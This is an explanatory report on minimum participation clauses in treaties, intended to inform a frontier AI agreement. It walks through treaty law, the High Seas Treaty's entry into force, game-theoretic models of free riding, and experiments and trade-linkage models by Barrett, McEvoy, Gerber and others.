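# Minimum participation clauses in treaties, and their use in an agreement on frontier AI

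## Free riding, ratification and the date a treaty takes effect

A minimum participation clause is the article of a treaty that sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify before the treaty binds anyone. The number, share or list of states in that article is the treaty's participation threshold. Many treaties have such a clause, and Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) note in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* that it is particularly common where a treaty protects something all countries share.

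A minimum participation clause determines when a treaty takes effect. It also makes each ratification a conditional promise, since a state takes on the treaty's duties only if enough others do. Economists, especially Scott Barrett of Columbia University, have asked whether such promises can change which states want to join. Anyone drafting an agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, would face the same question, and answering it requires some treaty law and a little game theory.

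### From signature to withdrawal

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules. Governments can sign a treaty once negotiators have adopted its text, but if the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to its terms. A signatory need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and even this duty ends once the state makes clear it does not intend to join.

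Ratification is the international act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. It is separate from any vote the state's parliament may hold. The United Nations' *Benefits of becoming party to the BBNJ Agreement* explains that, for that treaty, the step that matters internationally is depositing a formal document with the UN Secretary-General, who is the treaty's depositary. A state that did not sign in time can accede, which combines signature and ratification in one step.

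A state that has ratified a treaty may still owe very little under it until the treaty enters into force, which is when it becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it. The state may have to wait years for others to ratify before this happens. Under the Vienna Convention, a "contracting State" has consented to be bound by a treaty, whether or not it is in force, while a "party" is a state for which the treaty is in force. Before entry into force, a contracting state must not undermine the treaty's purpose, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed. It can also choose to apply some treaties provisionally.

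How long a treaty takes to come into effect depends on its threshold for participation. If the treaty does not set one, every negotiating state must consent first, so a single reluctant government can hold up all the rest. Modern multilateral treaties generally do not use this default, according to a United Nations handbook on the closing articles of treaties. Negotiators write their own condition instead.

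The High Seas Treaty is an agreement on protecting ocean life outside national waters. Article 68, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *2023 BBNJ Agreement* (2023), sets its entry into force at 120 days after the sixtieth state deposits its ratification or accession. Only the number of states matters, so a landlocked country's ratification counts as much as a major fishing power's. The European Union may also join, but its instrument does not count in addition to those of its member states.

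Governments adopted the BBNJ Agreement on 19 June 2023 and could sign it from 20 September of that year. Palau was the first to ratify, on 22 January 2024, according to *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*, by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). Sierra Leone and Morocco brought the count to 60 and 61 on 19 September 2025, and the treaty took effect on 17 January 2026. By then it had 83 parties and 145 signatories, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*. Germany signed on the first possible day but did not deposit its ratification until three years later, in September 2026. Membership reached 100 that same week, by the count in High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). Because the treaty was already in force, it takes effect for Germany on the thirtieth day after the deposit.

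States can also leave. Most multilateral treaties have an article on withdrawal, usually requiring at least a year's notice, as the High Seas Treaty does. Leaving some treaties takes longer. When President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, it could not do so until 4 November 2020. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because withdrawals leave it with fewer members than it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

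A treaty creates no obligations for a state that never joins, unless that state consents to them. The High Seas Treaty also puts little pressure on non-parties. Article 62 only requires parties to "encourage" them to join and to adopt laws consistent with the treaty.

### Why a state may prefer to let others pay

That freedom to stay out matters most when a treaty supplies a global public good, which benefits every country whether or not it contributed. Examples include an intact ozone layer and a stable climate. A state can then free ride, which means enjoying what the treaty's members provide without sharing the burden.

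*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes a 1988 conference in Toronto which concluded that the world should cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Emissions instead rose by 32 per cent through 2004. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg had each pledged to meet the Toronto target on their own, and none did. Barrett's explanation is that a country cutting emissions alone pays the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. If every country reasons this way, all end up worse off.

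A conditional promise may not prevent free riding. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy, provided that the other industrialised countries of the OECD adopted the same tax. The condition protected the Community from acting alone, but it gave the others no new reason to act. They declined, and the Community dropped the plan.

Trade agreements suffer less from free riding because trade takes place between pairs of countries (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*). If one country raises its tariffs, its partner can respond with tariffs on that country alone. Withholding a public good can't be targeted in this way. A country that stops protecting the climate to punish a free rider punishes every country, including itself.

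### Five states and one table

The same paper gives a numerical example of the temptation to free ride. Five identical states each choose whether to contribute to a public good. Every contribution gives 2 points to each of the five states, including the contributor. A state that does not contribute keeps 5 points it would otherwise have spent. So a state that stays out gets 5 points plus 2 for every contributor, while a contributor gets only the 2 for every contributor, counting itself.

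| Number of other states that contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if this state contributes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Payoff if it does not | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

Each state gets 5 if nobody contributes and 10 if everybody does. But in every column of the table, a state gets 3 points more by not contributing (the lower row). A contributor gives up 5 and gets 2 back, while the other 8 points that its contribution creates go to the other four states. A state does worst if it contributes alone, getting 2 while the others get 7 each.

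In general, if a state keeps α by not contributing, each contribution gives β to every state, and there are N states, the problem arises whenever βN > α > β. Here that means 10 > 5 > 2. A contribution is worthwhile for the group because βN > α, but it is a loss for the state that makes it because α > β. If β were larger than α, each state would contribute for its own sake and states wouldn't need a treaty.

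An outcome is a Nash equilibrium, or stable, if no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep to theirs. The outcome in which no state contributes is stable here, because a state that started contributing would reduce its payoff from 5 to 2. If every state contributes, any one of them could raise its payoff from 10 to 13 by dropping out, so that outcome is not stable. In a prisoners' dilemma like this one, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone cooperated than if no one did.

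From here on, this report treats joining a treaty and contributing to the public good as the same choice. The law supports this, since parties must perform a treaty in force in good faith. Barrett and Dannenberg add, drawing on Barrett's earlier work, that getting states to participate is harder than getting members to comply. This is still a simplification, because states sometimes ratify a treaty and then miss its targets, and real states are far from identical.

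### Reading a Schelling diagram

The economist Thomas Schelling developed a way of drawing such games that makes their differences easy to see. The horizontal axis shows how many other states join, here from zero to four. The vertical axis shows the payoff to one undecided state. One line shows its payoff from joining and another its payoff from staying out. For any number of other states joining, the undecided state prefers the option whose line is higher.

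For the five states above, the two lines are parallel. As the number of other states that join rises from zero to four, the payoff from staying out rises from 5 to 13, and the payoff from joining rises from 2 to 10. Every state is better off if all five join (10 points each) than if none do (5 points each), but any state that has joined would always gain 3 points by leaving.

If the lines cross, it is a different game. Two small changes to the example show this, and neither alters the payoff from joining.

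| Number of other states that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining, in all three games | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Staying out, prisoners' dilemma | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Staying out, chicken game | 1 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Staying out, coordination game | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the chicken game, disaster follows if no state joins, and each state then gets 1 instead of 5. A state therefore does better by joining if no other state has joined, but worse if all the others have. The stable outcome is that one state joins and four ride free. The state that joins gets only 2, but it would get 1 if it left. Each state would prefer to be one of the other four, much as each of two drivers speeding towards one another would prefer the other to swerve.

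In the coordination game, members can keep the benefits of the agreement to themselves, so a state outside gets 5 however many others join. A state that joins gets 2 if there are no other members and 4 if there is one, so it does better to stay out. With two other members it gets 6, so it does better to join, and the advantage grows with each further member. The game has two stable outcomes. Either nobody joins and each state gets 5, or everybody joins and each gets 10. The lines cross between one and two other members, at the tipping point, which is the number of other members beyond which a state does better by joining than by staying out.

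### The legal threshold and the tipping point

A participation threshold and a tipping point are both numbers of states, so they are easily confused. Negotiators choose the threshold, but the tipping point depends on what states gain and lose by joining.

Drafters can, however, choose a threshold based on the tipping point. Suppose the treaty in the coordination game above enters into force with a single ratification. The first state to ratify gets 2, and the others stay out because there is only one member. With a threshold of two, the first two parties get only 4 each at first, but each of the three states outside then does better by joining. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend a threshold that keeps the treaty from binding anybody until membership has passed the tipping point. A state then takes no risk by ratifying early, because it owes nothing if too few others follow, and if enough do,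 the rest will want to join too. A threshold of five would protect the early ratifiers as well, but it would also let any one state block the treaty.

In the prisoners' dilemma, the payoff lines never cross, so there is no tipping point at which to set a threshold. A threshold's possible effect there is much less obvious.

The High Seas Treaty grew from 61 members to 100 in the year after it reached its threshold, but that growth does not prove that tipping occurred. The sixtieth ratification started the countdown to the treaty taking effect, but it did not make staying out any harder. Some governments may simply have finished their domestic procedures. Others may have wanted a vote at the first conference of the parties, due in January 2027, since only parties can vote. The number of members also does not show how much a treaty requires of them. Barrett found in 2008 that all but four countries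 belonged to the UN's framework convention on climate change, and that compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions.

### Barrett's question

In the table of three games, the payoff from joining is always the same. The games differ only in what a state gets by staying out, and a treaty may be able to change that. Barrett asks whether the people who draft a treaty can choose which game states play, turning a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game.

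Barrett's own work gives reasons for doubt as well as hope. In 1994 he reached a discouraging result about self-enforcing agreements. His favourite example of success is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which combined a threshold with a ban on trade with non-parties. His standard example of failure is the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had a threshold but no such ban. Even a trade penalty deters free riding only if an outsider loses more from the penalty than it gains from free riding. The states that would have to write these rules also gain from free riding, so Carraro and colleagues ask what could lead them to bind themselves.

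## What a participation threshold does without any penalty for staying out

A treaty that puts no tariff or other penalty on non-parties must rely on what its members gain from it to keep them in. Courts can't force them to stay, because although one country can take another to the International Court of Justice, nobody can make the accused country defend itself there or bear a punishment, according to a paper from the UN's food agency, FAO. Economists therefore look for agreements that are self-enforcing, meaning that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

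### Why stable agreements are small when the gains are large

Later work still builds on *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994). In its basic model, the members of an agreement act together to maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own.

In the earlier example of five states, each state keeps 5 points if it does not contribute, and every contribution gives 2 points to all five. A state that contributes alone gets 2, and two contributors get 4 each, both less than the 5 that each state gets with no agreement. Three contributors get 6 each, so three is the smallest group that gains from an agreement. The two outsiders then get 11 each, their own 5 plus 6 from the members' contributions.

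The only stable agreement has three members. If one of them left, the other two would get only 4 each by continuing, so they would stop. Every state would then be back at 5, one point less than a member gets now, so no member leaves. A fourth state would get 8 by joining, but it already gets 11 outside. Larger groups are unstable because any one member can leave without stopping the rest. A state that leaves a group of four goes from 8 to 11, and one that leaves a group of five goes from 10 to 13.

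The five states together get 40 points from this agreement, compared with 25 if nobody contributes and 50 if everybody does, so it delivers 60 per cent of the possible gain. But Barrett and Dannenberg note that with these payoffs the agreement has three members however many states there are. Among 100 states, the three members would still get 6 each and the other 97 would get 11 each, while full cooperation would give every state 200. The agreement would then deliver 3 per cent of the possible gain.

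*Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2016) gives the size of the stable group as the smallest whole number that is at least α/β, where α is what a state keeps by not contributing and β is what each contribution gives to every state. Here α is 5 and β is 2, so α/β is 2.5 and the stable group has three states. If α stays at 5 and β changes, the five states end up with quite different agreements.

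| Benefit of one contribution to each state (β) | Gain per state if all five contribute | Size of the stable agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 2 |

When β is 1.1, states gain by contributing only if all five do it. Each knows that leaving would end the agreement, so all five join, for a gain of half a point. When β is 4, two states gain by contributing even if nobody else does, so the other three can rely on them to keep contributing. As contributions become more valuable, fewer states are needed to make them worthwhile, and it becomes easier for the rest to stay out.

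States can usually choose how much to do as well as whether to do it, but this does not make the agreement succeed. FAO's paper uses a version of Barrett's model in which ten identical countries each choose how much pollution to cut. A country's payoff is wQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total cut by all countries and q is its own cut, so each further unit costs more than the last. With w = 10 and c = 0.25, a country acting alone cuts 40 units. A member of an agreement also considers the benefit to the other members, so it cuts 40 units multiplied by the number of members. In an agreement with three members, each cuts 120 units.

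In this version, the remaining members punish a state that leaves by cutting less, but the punishment is too small. If one of four members leaves, the other three reduce their cuts from 160 to 120 units each, the leaver reduces its own from 160 to 40, and the total falls by 240. The leaver loses 2,400 in benefits but saves 3,000 in costs. With three members, the loss and the saving are equal at 1,600, so three is the largest stable group. Each member then gets 4,600 and each outsider 6,200, whereas full cooperation would give every country 20,000.

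Harsher punishments would deter more free riding, but the members would hurt themselves by carrying them out. Under the paper's other assumptions about costs and benefits, the stable agreement ranges from no countries to all of them, but agreements among many countries still arise only where cooperation would gain them very little. Barrett's 1994 article includes a second model in which countries meet repeatedly and can retaliate, as long as they would not later want to bargain the retaliation away. Barrett concludes that in both models agreements can do little when many countries share a resource.

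The threshold does not determine which three of the five states join, and each would rather stay out. McEvoy and Stranlund show that if states decide one after another and can see earlier decisions, the first two refuse. The last three then join, because each knows there will be no agreement unless it joins. States therefore do better by deciding early. *Not It*, a paper by McEvoy, reports an experiment on the same problem in which people opted out sooner when they gained more from free riding.

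### A threshold of three and a threshold of five

In Barrett's model, the members decide together whether to go ahead. A minimum participation clause writes a similar condition into the treaty, and it can require more states than the smallest group that gains by going ahead. For the five states, one state's payoffs depend on the threshold as follows.

| Number of other states that ratify | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
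|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold: ratify | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| No threshold: stay out | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Threshold of three: ratify | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Threshold of three: stay out | 5 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Threshold of five: ratify | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Threshold of five: stay out | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a threshold of three, a state does better by ratifying only if exactly two others ratify. It is then pivotal, meaning its ratification decides whether the treaty takes effect. If three others ratify, the treaty will take effect anyway, and the state does better by staying out. Three states ratify and two free ride, as in Barrett's model without a clause.

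With a threshold of five, every state is pivotal. Ratifying never leaves a state worse off than staying out, and if the other four ratify, it raises the state's payoff from 5 to 10. All five join, each gets 10, and nobody free rides. In theory, a clause can therefore solve this prisoners' dilemma without penalising anyone. Some real treaties have required every party to ratify. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) gives the example of the convention on the marine environment of the North-East Atlantic, which needed ratification by all 13 parties.

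A threshold of five also has a second stable outcome, in which nobody ratifies. If no other state is going to ratify, one state's ratification changes nothing, so it has no reason to ratify. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) regards outcomes of this kind as fragile, since a state would lose nothing by ratifying. That view is reasonable in theory, but the paper's own experiment, described below, suggests that groups can still get stuck in such outcomes.

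### Would the other four give up?

The threshold of five depends on a threat. Each state must believe that if it refuses, the others will drop the whole treaty.

Suppose four states have ratified and the fifth refuses. The clause keeps the treaty from binding anyone, so each of the five gets 5. But the four could get 8 each by going ahead without the fifth, either by amending the clause or by signing a new treaty among themselves with a lower threshold. If the fifth state expects this, it will refuse, because it would get 13 as the only outsider but 10 as a member.

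The same reasoning applies to the remaining four. One of them can refuse, expecting the other three to settle for 6 each, and get 11 instead of 8. The state that refused first now also gets 11, which is still more than 10. The refusals stop when three states remain, because two would get only 4 each and really would give up. So if states can rewrite the clause as easily as they wrote it, a threshold of five still ends in Barrett's group of three.

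Gerber and colleagues model this problem as a game in which players first try to form a group that needs everybody and, if that fails, try again with a lower threshold. Several outcomes are possible in theory, including the full group. But when Gerber and colleagues keep only the outcomes in which, at every stage, at least one player would lose by choosing differently, knowing about the fallback undermines the stricter rule, and the smaller group always forms at the second attempt.

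In a real negotiation, the four states would need time to agree on a new text, and some governments might have to return to their parliaments. Meanwhile, all five states would go without the treaty's benefits. The four may also resent a state that benefits without contributing enough to let the treaty fail. These factors make the threat more believable than the arithmetic implies. But a strict threshold is least convincing where cooperation is worth most. If each contribution gave every state 4 points, the four would each be giving up 16 points to keep 5, and it would be hard to believe that they would do it. Where states are unequal, it also matters which one refuses, since four small states may achieve little without a large one.

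### Protection for early ratifiers

Even if nobody believes the threat, the clause protects states that ratify early, as it does in the coordination game. With a threshold of three, no state can end up with less than the 5 it started with.

A state may stay out of a treaty because it fears that too few others will join, or because it hopes that enough will join without it. A participation threshold addresses only the first reason. If the threshold is three and three other states have ratified, a state still gains 3 points by staying out, the same as with no clause.

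Two experiments from the 1980s, which McEvoy and Stranlund summarise, suggest that the fear of committing when too few others do may matter less than one would expect. Groups of seven people each chose whether to keep $5 or give it to a common project, which succeeded only if enough of them gave. Some groups had a money-back guarantee that returned the $5 if too few people contributed, much as a participation threshold releases early ratifiers. The guarantee did not significantly change how many people contributed. Groups succeeded less often when they needed five contributors rather than three. The parallel with treaties is loose, because contributions beyond the required number achieved nothing in these experiments, whereas an extra country cutting its emissions usually helps.

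### Models in which states choose the threshold

So far we have taken the threshold as given. In practice negotiators choose it, knowing that some of them would like to free ride.

Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) studied the choice of threshold in *Creating a good atmosphere*, an article on the greenhouse effect. They varied the number of signatories a treaty needs, the number of countries that might take part and the way the benefits of action are spread among them. A higher threshold makes it more likely that any one ratification is decisive, but also that the treaty never takes effect. They found that the best threshold does not change much as circumstances vary, which is encouraging for drafters who know little about one another's interests. They also found that having many countries may improve a treaty's prospects, which is almost the reverse of Barrett's conclusion. One plausible reason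 is that a fixed number of signatories is easier to reach when more countries could join, though a treaty that gains only the required number may still do little.

Carraro and colleagues use a three-stage model to explain why free riders would bind themselves. First, the states choose a threshold by unanimous vote. Each state then decides whether to sign, at the same time as the others. Finally, they set their policies, such as how much to cut their emissions. In the model, the states choose a threshold that leads more of them to sign than would have without it. Some states may still stay out, even though they also vote for the threshold.

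The five-state example shows why they might. A state that is certain it will stay out gets 11 from free riding if three others join and 13 if four do, so it prefers a threshold of four to a threshold of three. It would not want a threshold of five, which the other four could not meet.

McEvoy and colleagues consider a state that doesn't yet know whether it will end up inside or outside the agreement, and assume it thinks it has the same chance as any other of being a member. With a threshold of three, it has a three-in-five chance of getting 6 and a two-in-five chance of getting 11, an average of 8. With a threshold of four the average is 9, and with five it is 10 for certain. So every state votes for a threshold of five, which is also best for the group as a whole. This helps to explain why such clauses are so common. Gerber and colleagues cite a 2001 analysis by S. Rutz in which almost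 every international environmental treaty had one.

These models avoid the question of whether the threat is credible by assuming that signatories cannot lower the threshold after the vote. Gerber and colleagues raise a different objection to the model of Carraro and colleagues. If states choose the threshold by a unanimous vote, one can ask why they accepted unanimity as the voting rule, then how they chose the procedure for accepting it, and so on without end.

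*Flexible Integration* (Harstad 2006) looks at clubs such as the European Union, where some members may want to cooperate more closely than others. Cooperation can be flexible, with each member taking part only if it benefits, or rigid, with all members moving together or not at all. Flexibility invites free riding. Harstad finds that it is still better when members differ a lot and their actions have little effect on one another, but that clubs choose rigidity too often. An earlier version of the paper shows that the best rule of its kind has two thresholds. If too few members are willing, nobody goes ahead, and if enough are willing, everybody must take part, including those who would rather not. The European Union can impose that kind of obligation because its members have already accepted its authority, but a new treaty can't impose it on a state that never joins.

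### What people do in the laboratory

McEvoy and colleagues tested their prediction on 72 people in fixed groups of six, who played 20 rounds. In every round, the group first voted on how many members an agreement would need, and the number with the most votes won. For 60 seconds, voters could see how the others were voting and change their own votes. Then each player decided whether to join, again seeing a running count of how many had joined and how many had refused. If enough players joined, the members contributed automatically. If too few joined, nobody contributed and each player got 10.

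In half the groups every contribution was useful, so the best agreement included all six players. They set the threshold at six in 72 per cent of rounds, and when they did, all six joined 95 per cent of the time. Across all thresholds, 85 per cent of rounds ended in an agreement, and the players earned 87.5 per cent of the maximum possible. In three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no threshold, that share was 60.5, 57.9 and 22 per cent. The comparison favours the clause, but the experiments differed in other ways, and McEvoy and colleagues did not run their own groups without a threshold.

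In the other half of the groups, contributions after the third were worthless, so the best agreement had three members and three free riders. Theory predicts that the players would vote for a threshold of three and then meet it, but they did so in only 23 per cent of rounds. They set the threshold at three about half the time, and then failed to reach it in more than half of those rounds. Often they set it at six, although three of the six contributions would then be worthless.

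Most of the failures at a threshold of three were deliberate. In 29 of the 31 cases, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for a threshold of three or more, and in 18 cases for exactly three. With equal payoffs, a member of a three-player agreement got 13.5 points and a free rider got 23.5, compared with 10 each if the agreement failed. A player who blocked the agreement therefore gave up 3.5 points and kept three free riders from gaining 13.5 each.

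McEvoy and colleagues explain this by inequality aversion, a dislike of earning less than others that can outweigh the gain from cooperating. A member earns 10 points less than three of the other five players, so the average gap across all five is 6 points. Someone who minds each point of that average gap more than about 0.58 times as much as they value a point of their own will block the agreement. The same people may still vote for a threshold of three, because they like the small agreement as long as they are not in it.

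Since the groups stayed together for 20 rounds, some players may have refused for a simpler reason, to teach the others not to count on them later. McEvoy and Stranlund reshuffled their groups of ten after every round, which largely removes that motive. Their threshold was the smallest number of members that gained from cooperating, which the players knew, rather than a legal clause. McEvoy and Stranlund varied this number and how much better off outsiders ended up than members.

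| Members needed | Outsiders' lead over members | Rounds with an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 96% |
| 6 | 7 | 87% |
| 3 | 15 | 75% |
| 6 | 15 | 62% |

Groups formed fewer agreements when the outsiders' lead was larger, whether they needed three members or six. People who cared only about their own earnings would have formed an agreement every time. The groups that differed only in the outsiders' lead were at different universities, so differences between the campuses could have affected this comparison. But within Appalachian State University, groups that needed six members and faced the small lead formed agreements more often than groups that needed three and faced the large one. This supports the explanation that free riding itself puts people off more than the difficulty of assembling a bigger group does.

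Gerber and colleagues imposed the threshold on groups of four in an experiment with 196 students at the University of Hamburg. Each student received 20 points in each of ten rounds. Members of an agreement had to contribute all 20, and every point contributed gave 0.4 points to each of the four players. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 points. If three joined and the fourth contributed nothing, each member earned 24 points and the free rider earned 44.

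| Rule | Rounds with an agreement | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three must join | 44% | 9.3 |
| All four, then at least three if that fails | 53% | 12.4 |

Agreements did not form significantly more often, in the statistical sense, when three members were enough than when all four had to join, and contributions were clearly lower. Three places are easier to fill than four, but each player was less willing to take one. Free riders did not gain from the lower threshold either. They earned 27.1 points on average, slightly less than the 28.2 that the average player earned in groups where all four had to join.

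The students in Hamburg seem to have minded inequality less than the players in the American experiments. Gerber and colleagues estimate that at most a third of the students were strongly averse to it. Many groups repeatedly formed three-member agreements and tolerated a free rider.

The unanimity rule also did worse than theory suggests. Joining was safe and could only help, yet 43 per cent of rounds ended without an agreement. Groups of six that had chosen the same rule themselves failed only 5 per cent of the time. The most likely reason is that those players had just seen one another vote and could watch each other join, while the students in Hamburg decided at the same time, without knowing what the others would do. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2009) likewise found that coordination often fails when people play such a game only once.

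The groups with a second chance test the threat to walk away. They knew that a group of three could still go ahead if the full group failed, so the refined theory predicts only three-member agreements. In fact, two thirds of their agreements included all four players, so the fallback weakened the strict rule less than the theory implies. After a failed first attempt, only about 30 per cent of second attempts produced an agreement, compared with 44 per cent of attempts by groups that needed three members from the start. Part of the gap must arise because the groups that needed a second attempt were those with an unwilling member. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the others also learned from the first failure that somebody intended to free ride.

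Gerber and colleagues cautiously recommend strict thresholds for real agreements, including a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. One reason to hesitate is that larger groups are less likely to achieve full participation. If each of four players independently joins 87 per cent of the time, all four join in 57 per cent of rounds, the rate observed in Hamburg. With 20 equally willing players, all would join only about 6 per cent of the time.

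## How trade measures turn joining into a coordination game

Without a penalty for staying out, strict thresholds are hard to reach and lower ones let some states free-ride. Barrett proposed a solution in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997). In his model, treaty members threaten trade sanctions against states that stay out. The threat can bring every state in, as long as a minimum participation clause coordinates them. If it works, members never restrict trade, because no state is left outside.

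The minimum participation clause is still necessary because sanctions by one or two states deter nobody. Barrett and Dannenberg show this in a simpler model that uses the five-state example from the previous sections. Their model gives a formula for the tipping point and allows for retaliation by states outside the treaty.

### A choice between two trading blocs

The model starts with trade alone. Each of N identical states trades with all the others and can put a tariff on any partner's goods. A state's payoff from trading with a partner depends on both states' tariff choices.

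| Tariffs between two states | Payoff to the first state |
|---|---|
| Only the first state imposes one | a |
| Neither imposes one | b |
| Both impose one | c |
| Only the partner imposes one | d |

A state's highest payoff (a) comes from imposing a tariff when its partner does not, followed by free trade (b), a trade war (c), and facing a tariff without imposing one (d). Each state therefore does better by imposing a tariff whatever its partner does, but both prefer free trade to a trade war. The threat of targeted tariffs can solve this two-player prisoners' dilemma, so in the model every state joins the trade agreement and trade is free.

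Some states may link trade to the public good through what Barrett and Dannenberg call a coercive trade agreement. Its members contribute to the public good, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on everyone else. The outsiders contribute nothing and trade freely among themselves. They also put tariffs on the members unless something prevents them, since c is better for them than d.

Members could instead reward each other by lowering tariffs among themselves, which would be less controversial. But when Barrett and Dannenberg wrote in 2019, tariffs were already low, so there was little room to lower them further. They cite work by the economist Ralph Ossa suggesting that countries would lose much more from higher tariffs than they would gain from lower ones.

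Suppose that k other states have joined. As before, α is what a state keeps by not contributing and β is what each contribution gives to every state. The payoffs to one undecided state are:

- Joining: β(k + 1) + bk + c(N − k − 1)
- Staying out: α + βk + b(N − k − 1) + ck

A state that joins has free trade with the k members and a trade war with the N − k − 1 outsiders. If it stays out, it has free trade with the outsiders and a trade war with the members. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the advantage of joining:

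(b − c)(2k − (N − 1)) − (α − β)

The first part is the effect on trade, which favours joining only when more than half of the other states have joined. The second part, α − β, is the gain from free riding. The tipping point is the value of k at which the two cancel out:

k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c))

So the tipping point is half of the other states plus enough additional states to outweigh the gain from free riding. The more each state loses from a trade war with one partner (b − c), the fewer additional states are needed.

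Joining must also be a country's better choice when all the others have joined, which requires (b − c)(N − 1) to be larger than α − β. That is, free trade with everybody must be worth more than free riding. If it isn't, the game is still a prisoners' dilemma, and linking the two issues cannot help.

In the five-state example, α is 5 and β is 2, so the gain from free riding is 3 points. Barrett and Dannenberg set c at zero and compare two cases, one where free trade with each partner is worth 3 points and one where it is worth 1.

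| Number of other states that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join, b = 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Stay out, b = 3 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Join, b = 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Stay out, b = 1 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

When b is 3, the tipping point is 4/2 + 3/6, or 2.5, so a state does better by joining once three others have joined. When b is 1, the tipping point is 4/2 + 3/2, or 3.5, so a state does better by joining only if all four others have. In both cases, each state gets 5 points more if everybody joins than if nobody does. If b were 0.5, free trade with all four partners would be worth 2 points, less than the 3 points from free riding. The tipping point would be 5, and since there are only four other states, no state would do better by joining.

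The tipping point can be expressed as a share of the other states. When b is 3, free trade is worth 12 points in total and free riding is worth a quarter of that, so the tipping point is a half plus half of that quarter, or 62.5 per cent. When b is 1, free riding is worth three quarters as much as free trade, and the tipping point rises to 87.5 per cent. However valuable trade is, the share stays above a half because outsiders can trade with each other.

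### Thresholds of three and four

Drafters can use these numbers to decide where to set the participation threshold. Suppose b is 3 and the treaty enters into force with three ratifications. If only one or two states ratify, the treaty binds nobody, there are no tariffs, and each state still gets the 17 points it would have had without a treaty. If three ratify, each of the other two gets 14 points if both stay out, but 17 if it joins alone. Each therefore joins, and once both have joined, all five states get 22.

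When b is 1, the threshold has to be four. The last state then gets 14 points by joining and 13 by staying out, so it joins too. In the published version of their paper, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude that a suitable threshold ensures that states reach the better of the two stable outcomes. That outcome is not guaranteed if each state decides on its own whether to link the issues.

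A threshold below the tipping point can leave the treaty's parties worse off than before. If b is 3 and the treaty takes effect with two parties, each of the three outsiders gets 12 points by joining and 15 by staying out. They stay out, and the two parties get 7 points each, compared with 17 before the treaty.

This use of a threshold differs from a rule that every state must ratify. A threshold of five with no trade measure works only if each state believes that the other four would abandon the treaty if it stayed out. With a trade measure, the other four go ahead anyway. When b is 3, the last state gets 22 points by joining. It would get 25 by free riding on the other four if it could keep free trade with them, but the trade measure reduces that to 13. So no single state can block the treaty, and no state has to believe that the others would give up something valuable out of principle.

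How safe it is to ratify still depends on whether the outsiders act in their own interest. If b is 3 and two states stay out against their own interest, the three parties get 12 points each, 5 fewer than without a treaty. A threshold of four would prevent this loss, because four parties get 17 points each, the same as without a treaty, even if the fifth state never joins. If b is 1, the four parties get 11 points each, 2 more than without a treaty. Drafters who doubt that the remaining states will join promptly therefore have a reason to set the threshold higher than the formula requires, although a higher threshold is harder to reach.

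### What retaliation changes

If the outsiders did not retaliate, far fewer states would have to join before the rest wanted to. For example, in the case where b is 1, suppose that a state gets 1.5 points from taxing a partner that does not respond (a), and that the partner then gets −1 (d). Barrett and Dannenberg leave the values of a and d open.

| Number of other states that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
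|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join, no retaliation | 8 | 9.5 | 11 | 12.5 | 14 |
| Stay out, no retaliation | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Join, retaliation | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Stay out, retaliation | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Retaliation raises the number of other states that must have joined before a state wants to join, from one to all four. It takes 1.5 points from a member for each outsider and reduces an outsider's losses by 1 point for each member, and both effects make staying out more attractive. Barrett and Dannenberg prove that retaliation always raises the tipping point if the game is a coordination game both with and without it.

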